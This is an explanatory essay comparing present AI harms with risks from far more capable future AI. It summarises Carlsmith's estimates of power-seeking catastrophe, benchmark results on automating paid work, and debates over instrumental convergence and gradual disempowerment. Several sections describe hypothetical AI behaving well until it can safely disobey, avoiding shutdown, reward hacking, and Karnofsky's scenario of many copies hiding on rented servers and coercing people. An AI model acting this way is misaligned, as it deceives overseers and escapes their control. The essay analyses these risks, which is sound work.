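# Why concern about far more capable future AI differs from concern about present AI

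## What is the disagreement about, and what do "near-term" and "long-term" mean?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) takes two broad forms. One is about present systems, the models and products in use in late 2026, including agents that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The other is about systems that do not exist yet and would outperform humans at most jobs. People with either concern say AI is dangerous, but they disagree about which danger should come first when governments write laws, funders give money and researchers choose what to study.

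The two dangers look very different. Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly marks a man's claim as fraudulent, and the office stops his payments. He may lose his home, but he can appeal, a court can order the office to pay him, and the office can go back to having clerks read the claims. Now suppose a country has spent ten years handing its banks, power grid and supply chains to AI systems because they do the work better than any staff it could hire. Its people come to want the systems to do something different, but no vote or court order changes what the systems do. Nothing like this second case has happened, and whether it could is part of the disagreement. The first kind of damage, along with fraud and sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people), is called present harms.

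### How the dispute became public

Academics had argued about this for years before the public heard of it in the spring of 2023. That March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a temporary halt to AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind present systems, then warned about the dangers of large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded on 15 May that experts had warned for many years about risks that were "real and here now", and asked readers to focus on those and set the science fiction aside.

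Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the one-sentence statement that most people in the dispute still refer to. The statement called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, but leaders from Meta did not. The statement did not specify a date or a type of AI. The press release attributed the danger to "advanced, future AI systems", and also called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

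A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), challenged the statement's lack of a date. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should call for eliminating the systems instead of trying to make them safe. The companies kept their data centres running, so either their leaders had later systems in mind or they did not mean what they had signed. The reply also asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the pandemic then under way, the war in Ukraine or climate change.

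In June the scientific journal Nature joined in with an unsigned editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which made two objections to talk of extinction. It argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to race one another for AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both objections concern the effects of talking about extinction, not whether the risk is real. That omission annoyed even readers with no strong stake in the matter. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized the editorial for dismissing the concern without engaging with it. Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), singled out the editorial's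 closing charge of "fearmongering". Others, including Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), saw no reason why people could not discuss both present and doomsday risks.

The editorial's title summarizes what people now call the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes two research communities behind this debate, AI ethics, which works mainly on issues such as bias, privacy and misinformation in present-day technology, and AI safety, which works mainly on what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control. He had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is a mathematician who places his own work nearer to AI safety,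 so readers may want to allow for that.

### What the two labels run together

Writers on both sides have long described the split as "near-term" versus "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions in the literature and found that the terms were not two ends of one scale. For example, a 2017 guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is "much more advanced than it is today", so an issue can meet both definitions or neither.

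Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, all of them matters of degree. Capability is how advanced the AI being studied is, from today's systems to much more advanced ones. Impact is when the effects on society occur, from immediately to much further into the future. Certainty ranges from problems that researchers understand fairly well to speculative ones. Extremity is how far research should favour effects that might be very large over studying effects of every size. The first two are different readings of what it means for an issue to be near or far, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as reasons people give for picking one subject over another.

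The dimensions tend to be correlated. Anyone who wants to work on the largest possible harms will probably have to accept speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension causes much of the hostility between the camps. But the correlation is weak enough to be misleading, as some hypothetical cases show.

| Case | Example | Near-term or long-term? |
|---|---|---|
| Present system, brief effects | A shop's chatbot quotes the wrong refund terms, and a clerk corrects them the same week | Near-term on every reading |
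| Present system, lasting effects | Lenders' scoring software marks down one district for years, and families there have less to leave to their children | Near-term by capability, long-term by impact |
| Advanced AI, arriving soon | Systems that outperform people at most jobs come into use in the early 2030s, and most households lose their wages within a few years | Long-term by capability, near-term by date |
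| Advanced AI, arriving late | Similar systems come into use in the 2090s, and the people of that time cannot overrule them | Long-term on every reading |

Only the first and last rows fit the labels "near-term" and "long-term." Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the second row. They ask, for instance, whether injustices that current algorithmic systems spread could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need a lot of data are affecting people's expectations of privacy. They describe most of their own research as being about the medium- to long-lasting effects of AI that is not much more capable than today's.

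The third row shows the difference between when an issue arises and how long its consequences last, which the four dimensions handle less well. The paper lists the two separately in its initial criticism of the confusion, but its final scheme puts both under "impact". The difference matters a good deal for the dispute about advanced AI, because a technology can arrive in five years and have effects that last for centuries, or arrive in seventy years and be a passing nuisance.

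A "long-term risk" may therefore be a risk to people now alive. Someone who is thirty in late 2026 will be fifty-four in 2050. Häggström proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term" for this reason. He writes that as late as 2021, estimates of the time until a decisive breakthrough tended to run to decades, but by 2024 many were under ten years, so calling the event "long-term" invited confusion. One can reject those estimates and still accept that the label is confusing, because it doesn't specify when the risk would arise. A person who fears advanced AI in the 2030s also doesn't need to accept longtermism, the moral view that improving the far future is a key priority of our time, because caring about themselves or their children is reason enough for concern.

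Loose vocabulary has also led people to argue against positions that nobody held. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten human existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as one over how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

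People also take the same side for different reasons. One researcher studies present systems because she thinks society owes most to those who are worst off. Another does so because he thinks advanced AI is too far away or too hard to predict for anyone to do useful work on it. A third may think that today's problems are as serious as anything to come. New evidence of fast progress in AI should shift the second researcher's view but might not affect the first's.

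### Advanced AI, AGI and superintelligence

Much of the remaining confusion comes from the names for future systems. Advanced AI means AI that can outperform humans at most jobs. There is no agreement that any such system exists yet. A system would meet this definition as soon as it could do the work, even if employers took another twenty years to adopt it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a disputed label for AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. It differs from advanced AI because it only has to match humans rather than outperform them, and because the definition leaves out manual work. A system that can't plaster a ceiling could still count as AGI. Writers often use the term even more loosely. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention a 2016 White House report that used the phrase "long-term concerns of AGI", as if long-term concerns and concerns about AGI were the same.

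Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain, is a higher bar than either. Some authors define it more strictly. The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* describes "super AI" as superior to human intelligence on all tasks, and considers it even more speculative than general AI. By that definition, a machine that surpassed everyone at science, strategy and persuasion but not at writing jokes would not qualify, though it would presumably worry people just as much.

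Existential risk describes an outcome and isn't tied to any one level of AI capability. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about ethicists who object to talk of existential risk, quotes a definition that covers both the destruction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the drastic curtailment of its potential. As the term is used here, the loss must be both drastic and permanent. So the country that cannot overrule its AI systems would be a case of existential risk if the whole world were permanently in that position, even if nobody had died.

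The phrase "most jobs" also needs care, because people confuse it with "most tasks" and "most economically valuable work". If every job consisted of ten tasks and an AI did nine of them better than people do, it would outperform humans at 90% of tasks but at none of the jobs, since each employer would still have to pay someone to do the tenth. Job descriptions would change a great deal, but workers would keep at least some of their bargaining power.

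Counting by economic value gives yet another result. Suppose that out of a hundred workers, forty work at desks and earn $100,000 a year each, while sixty cook, build and care for the old and earn $40,000 each. The desk workers earn $4.0 million in total and the others $2.4 million. An AI better than all forty desk workers would outperform humans at 62.5% of the work by value but only 40% of the jobs. It would meet the threshold of "most economically valuable work" but not that of "most jobs". Robots that cooked, built and cared for the old better than people do would meet only the "most jobs" threshold. Forecasts are therefore hard to compare unless they state which threshold they use.

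### How far present systems are from "most jobs"

No test measures how well AI can do a whole job. In the closest tests, AI agents do pieces of paid work, and people compare the results with what a professional produced.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and gave AI agents the same assignments. The projects include product animations, floor plans, data analysis and small web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and about $633. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.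 Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

At the launch in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, less than a year later, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 15.8%, roughly six times the earlier rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so it would be safer to treat them as a minimum than as the current state.

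Some of the rise comes from better working conditions for the agents. The early runs allowed $30 of computing per project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that they also allowed only one hour, on machines with little of the relevant software. The newer runs allow up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), and a second agent criticises each draft until it approves the work or the budget runs out. But Claude Opus 4.5 had much of the improved set-up, including the longer time limit, and scored only about 4%, so improvements in the models must account for a good part of the rise.

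In one failed project, GPT-5.5 was asked for a bathroom design with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. It delivered a crude, untextured model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. The pass rate does not fall on projects that took people longer. Agents finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art or code, but fail at things a skilled professional does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recording.

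Present systems look far stronger on a second test, OpenAI's GDPval. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, most of them research and writing. Experts devised the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average, and expert judges compare the AI's work with a human's. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the judges rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work better than the professional's in 60% of cases and equal in another 14%. The ordinary GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71% of cases on GDPval but met the standard on only 2.5% of RLI projects, though it was run at different settings. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents and spreadsheets, while RLI projects call for video, sound and 3D models with many small details to get right, and AI systems are weaker at those.

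Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the tasks on each new model but reports Elo ratings, which compare the models with one another and not with people. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts Claude Opus 5 more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, which by the usual formula means that a judge would prefer its work about 64% of the time. The first version of this ranking also used an AI model as the judge, which may be unreliable. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the RLI, the judge put the models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human evaluators had passed 6.25%.

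The most recent evidence comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models were graded by the standards staff apply to colleagues. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. In February, one of Epoch's researchers had tried something similar with his own job, and the AI failed every task. The 65% is a share of the points on a grading scheme, not the share of tasks the models finished to a usable standard.

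Present systems may already be close to the "most tasks" bar in some kinds of written office work. They are still a good way off the "most jobs" bar, and further than the scores alone suggest, because of what the tests leave out. RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes anything that needs physical labour, dealings with a client or months of waiting to see whether the result was good. In both RLI and GDPval, the agent receives one complete set of instructions, which no client later changes, and hands in one set of files. An accountant, by contrast, has to find out what the client wants, remember what went wrong last year and notice when the instructions are mistaken. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would mean people spending more of their day planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

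## What would change once AI outperforms people at most jobs?

When a present system does bad work, someone who understands the work can usually find the fault, and someone in charge can correct the system or stop using it. Most people who expect advanced AI to pose a new kind of danger, not just a larger one, expect one of those safeguards to fail. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the risk with that of nuclear accidents. Contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to avoid the clean-up crew, whereas a capable AI system with aims of its own might try to do both.

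### Checking work that no person can match

Tests of present AI systems depend on people who can recognize good work. An evaluator can reject a bathroom design because she knows what a usable one looks like. Once AI outperforms the evaluators, this method works only where checking is much easier than doing. For example, a person who can't cut keys can still confirm that a key opens a lock. But hardly anyone could read a million lines of new banking software and rule out a flaw hidden by a better programmer, and a forty-year pension plan may not fail until the end of its term.

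Once AI outperforms people at most jobs, people would have to trust a system's record or have a second AI system check it, though the second system's reliability would also be uncertain. Looking inside the system isn't yet a good alternative. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers still understand little of how their models work, and that the tools for explaining them can produce "interpretability illusions", plausible but misleading explanations.

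A record of good behavior is also weaker evidence than it seems. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Carlsmith notes that if those goals are long-term, the system could have reason to behave well long after its release, because open disobedience would lead people to correct it. It would have reason to disobey once it had a good chance of getting away with it. The same is true of an embezzler, but a company can hire auditors who know as much about accounting as he does, while people may not know enough to check an AI that outperforms them.

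People already rely on experts they can't check. A patient can't judge her surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and lawyers and insurers can hire those surgeons to review it. If AI systems outperformed every surgeon, the only fully competent critics would be other AI systems. Nobody knows whether systems from rival companies would expose one another's mistakes or make the same ones.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

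In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks whether people who noticed something wrong could still stop AI systems that had turned on them. He leaves aside why the systems would do so. Earlier writers such as Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that could hack, persuade and invent its way past all opposition. Karnofsky thinks AI could pose this danger without being superintelligent. The AI in his example can do what a person could do working remotely from a computer, about as well as a person would.

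Its advantage is in numbers. Developing a model, or "training" it, takes far more computing power than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on creating Windows than anyone spends on running it. When training ends, the developer still has the machines and can use them to run copies:

copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy needs for a year

Karnofsky took both quantities from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing computers with brains. Assuming such a system would arrive around 2036, he estimated that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treats the figure as a starting point because the copies could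 earn money to rent more machines and could also find ways to run on less computing power.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a different count in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects millions of copies, which he says fits the computing clusters projected for about 2027, with each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at fifty times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 150 million people, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Amodei adds that the physical world or slow software may slow the copies down. For example, an AI would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

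Running costs may also be higher than Karnofsky assumed. In the recent tests on freelance projects, the agents' computing budgets were between a quarter and three quarters of what the median client had paid. Those budgets are upper limits and reflect prices, so the actual running costs could be lower, but they suggest that extra copies of an AI doing difficult work may not be almost free to run.

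Karnofsky thinks that switching off servers would make things harder for the AI systems but wouldn't stop them. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, which would look to the police like ordinary human property. They could also exploit security holes in a company's servers to appear to be doing its work while doing something else. If armies already used AI to operate drones, the AI systems might fairly easily defend territory. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a chance to act together.

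Karnofsky gives a similar answer to people who expect rival companies' systems to keep each other in check. Those checks work only if the systems don't side with one another against people. This is the weakest part of his case, because he asks readers to assume that the systems share an aim and coordinate, and leaves the reasons for other essays. But copies of a single model, unlike human workers, all share any serious flaw in that model.

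### Less time to react

A system that outperformed people at most jobs would probably outperform at least some of the people who build AI, and its developer could set a large share of its copies to work on the next system. Swoboda and colleagues trace the extreme version of this idea, called an intelligence explosion, to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, and so on.

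A much smaller speed-up would cause trouble too. Suppose a government takes three years to investigate a problem, write a law and hire inspectors. If AI research ran at four times its present pace, the inspectors would start work after the equivalent of twelve years of progress at today's rate, with a law written for systems that companies had stopped selling. Courts, unions and schools would face the same difficulty, since they would not speed up as much unless they also handed their work over to AI.

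More research doesn't guarantee proportionally faster progress, because experiments need chips and electricity. A thousand extra researchers who share the same machines may spend most of their time waiting to use them. How much of the leading companies' work AI already does is a question of measurement. Carlsmith puts little weight on a sudden leap. He thinks failures could keep getting worse even if AI improved gradually and everyone was watching, because safer methods may be more expensive or perform worse. He calls this disadvantage an "alignment tax", and a company that accepts it falls behind one that doesn't.

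### Losing leverage without a revolt

In the dangers described so far, AI systems act against people's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that involves no revolt. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to decide their collective future, suddenly or gradually, and the paper is about the gradual kind.

Governments and firms look after people partly because they need them. A state needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. When train drivers strike over pay, the transport minister meets their union because the trains have stopped. If AI systems drove the trains, a strike wouldn't stop them, and the minister wouldn't have to meet the union. The drivers could still vote, but they would have lost their other means of making the minister listen. If the same thing happened to most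 workers, the government would collect its taxes mainly from the owners of AI systems and would have more reason to please them than to please anyone else.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) summarizes how Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to displace people. In the economy, AI replaces labour and then takes over decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy that citizens cannot effectively influence. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. For example, a firm that keeps a slower human manager may lose customers to one that doesn't. The result would be effectively irreversible, and it could happen without any AI system disobeying an instruction. This differs from the build-up of smaller harms, such as surveillance and manipulation, that Jedlička finds in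 a separate account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

Whether AI outperforms people at most tasks or at most jobs matters a great deal, because people lose their leverage only when employers can do without them entirely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made one argument about losing control of AI more precise by breaking it into six premises and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. All six are about what happens by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it.

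The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do. A system could meet this definition without outperforming people at most jobs. For example, it could be superb at hacking and strategy but unable to do plumbing.

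| Premise | Estimate, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
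| 5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate for incentives is below 100% because Carlsmith thought collections of specialized programs might do the work without any one system planning and understanding its situation. That doubt looks weaker in late 2026, when companies sell agents that plan and act through software tools.

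His estimate of how hard it would be to build safe systems is low for someone so worried. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, because developers use machine learning to find systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they don't directly control or understand the goals that result. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many problems. The remaining risks are that systems successfully pretend to be safe, that managers overrate their control, and that companies release a system they know is risky because a rival is about to release one.

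Carlsmith also expects warning signs before any trillion-dollar disaster, so his fourth premise requires that people fail to respond well enough to them. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thinks damage on that scale is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone, so he puts the fifth premise at only 40%.

Some people would reject the final premise. They might think that AI systems would use the future well, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent being would come to see what is right. Carlsmith doubts this, and gives the example of a system programmed to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He accepts that sharing power with AI might one day be the right choice, but he objects to AI systems forcing it on people who never chose it.

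### What the multiplication is worth

The six estimates multiply to about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. For someone who is certain that APS systems will be possible and that companies will want them, the first two estimates become 100%, and the product is 9.9% if the other four stay the same.

These figures are one well-informed person's degrees of belief, not measurements. A life insurer can estimate a customer's chance of dying by counting deaths among similar people, but there are no past cases of people building APS systems to count. Small changes to the estimates can also greatly change the overall probability. If the first five were each ten percentage points lower, it would be 1.8%, and if they were each ten points higher, it would be 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates, it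 ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Splitting an argument into premises can lower the probability a forecaster gives its conclusion. A forecaster who avoids going above 90% on any premise can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, however good the evidence is. It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when estimating the later ones. If the world has already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, that failure is evidence of how well it will handle what comes next. If two premises each seem 40% likely but are always both true or both false, their joint probability is 40%, while multiplying them as if they were unrelated gives 16%.

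Carlsmith tried to allow for this by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but he didn't consider it a strong check because he had already spent a long time with the longer version. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. His figure also excludes dangers that involve no power-seeking by AI, which would seem to cover much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. He warns that the figure could be too high as well, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

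The total on its own is a poor guide to what anyone should do. Multiplying the estimates is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people with totals of 1% and 40% can compare their estimates and may find that they disagree only about whether governments would respond to a warning. They then know what to argue about and which news should change their minds.

### Is intelligence a single thing, and is it power?

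Some critics think the argument is wrong to assume that machines can become "more intelligent" than people. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied in October 2026. Pinker wrote that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment allow.

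Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that his argument requires no more precise definition. He also pointed to evidence that abilities go together. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have reported similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He accepted that AI is much better at some things than others, but expected it to keep improving until it surpasses people even at what it does worst.

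According to Alexander, Pinker also suggested in 2022 that larger models would not overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 then overcame them easily. This poor forecast suggests that the argument about the nature of intelligence is a bad guide to what AI will be unable to do, though it doesn't refute the argument.

Whether intelligence falls on a single scale may not matter very much. Carlsmith defines his systems by particular tasks, and the "most jobs" bar counts jobs one at a time, so neither requires a general quantity called intelligence. The other half of the objection is stronger, because someone can be good at reasoning without being able to get their way.

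History gives little support to the idea that the more intelligent species always wins. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, and that many of the species that died out were likely more intelligent than plants. Carlsmith similarly concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that an uneducated human alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee. Human power comes from large groups that share tools and knowledge. The number of AI copies matters for the same reason, since copies could form large groups too. Carlsmith later described AI development as an attempt to build something like "a second advanced species", which makes the comparison with one very intelligent individual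 less relevant.

The example of the plants doesn't offer much comfort either. They killed off other species without wanting to and without being clever.

### Would such systems seek power?

A very capable AI would not necessarily try to control people. The usual reason to expect that it would is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. An AI designed to cure cancer and an AI designed to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off.

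David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of this idea move too quickly from what would be useful to agents to what agents will do. He has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even most bank robbers don't want to rule the world. The argument for existential risk requires that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim "catastrophic goal pursuit" and thinks nobody has established it.

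Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not frightening. In the examples that worry researchers, the misalignment is greater. One system, trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, and learned to turn the brick on its end instead. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad says that such cases come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

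Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the case for power-seeking on a mathematical footing in 2021. As Thorstad presents their model, an agent moves between states, and each state s carries a reward R(s). The agent's power in a state depends on how much reward it could collect from there on, averaged over the different goals it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

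Here V* is the value of the best available plan starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer options.

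For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with two places and stay for good in whichever it prefers. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and switching off gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, a patient agent should stay on. With nine places and a different reward for each outcome, switching off would be best in only one assignment out of ten. Counted this way, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

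Thorstad answers with a trick he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off switch with a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has eighteen states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the best outcome in nine out of ten assignments. Perhaps real agents would behave this way, in which case the danger has an easy solution. More likely, a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep forever is much the same as being off. But then we can't infer much about what an agent will do from the number of states. By the same reasoning, a man who could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her would probably be a criminal, since three of his four options are crimes.

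This is a convincing objection to the theorem as evidence for catastrophe, because training doesn't pick goals at random. It is less damaging to Carlsmith, who claims only that some deployed systems would seek power on a large scale. If a few companies supply most of the world's AI, a serious fault in one widely used model could be enough for that. The conversation with GPT-4o is also weak evidence, since a system that understood morality but had other aims would give the same answer. Thorstad himself observes that a system hoping to disempower people would hardly tell them so. The remaining question is which goals training produces, and we can't answer it with a theorem or an analogy with bank robbers.

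### Would people have chances to stop it?

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker answered the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one". Richards and colleagues expand on this, arguing that AI depends on people for energy, raw materials, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably realize that it needs people, much as people need plants for oxygen, and want to keep them alive. It could do without people only if the whole economy ran automatically, from mining and shipping to building power stations. That would take a long time, especially as robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major step. An AI could kill many people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but someone would first have to build those weapons and put it in charge of them.

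Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "checkpoints" argument and divide the opportunities into those before and after superintelligence arrives. They think the later ones are poor. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to many locations and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. It might also be so involved in running power grids and banks that switching it off would itself cause a disaster.

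That reply works only for superintelligence. A system somewhat better than people at most jobs might fail at any of these schemes or get caught. Karnofsky would answer that a large number of such systems could make up for their modest ability, but they would have to coordinate in secret, which people could detect.

Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the choice not to build a dangerous system. For that to work, people have to recognize that a system is dangerous before they finish it, and then everyone able to build it has to hold back. Recognizing the danger in time is hard because new models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict. On holding back, they point to the open letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause for six months. None of the leading companies did so, even though the profits from such systems were still small.

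Companies' refusal of one request for a pause doesn't prove that they would ignore a clear emergency. But several of the checkpoints are also less distinct than they appear. Richards and colleagues describe a fully automated economy as a remote condition for danger, yet AI that outperforms people at most jobs would bring it much closer, because most jobs involve physical work. Different firms would each decide to replace some miners or some electricians, without anyone voting on whether the economy should still need people.

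### Would institutions slow it down?

AI could outperform people at most jobs well before organizations use it widely. This gap between capability and use is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because organizations have to rearrange their work and regulators limit what firms may do where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that could buy a system that diagnoses patients better than its doctors do would still have to decide who is liable for errors, connect the system to its records and persuade the staff to use it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people would have a long time to find faults, write rules and keep control of important decisions.

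Some firms will adopt AI faster than factories adopted electricity. Factories had to rewire their machinery, while a firm that already uses one AI model can often switch to a better one within a day. Competition also pressures slow firms and cautious countries to keep up. Carlsmith expects backlash, regulation and liability to make risky systems less attractive, but he also expects less responsible developers to go ahead with them and others to follow to avoid being left behind.

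Slow adoption would help much more against some dangers than others. It would delay the loss of human leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can't happen until employers and governments stop needing people. It would do less about the danger from large numbers of AI copies, because a developer could run millions of them on its own machines before any hospital had signed a contract to use them. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AI systems could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single system that copied itself would have little competition for server space.

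Jedlička similarly complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment like Kulveit's include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, he argues that technology may make a change possible, but people decide whether to go through with it. They act on what they believe is happening to them. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, workers who expect AI to make them unnecessary may organize against it long before it can.

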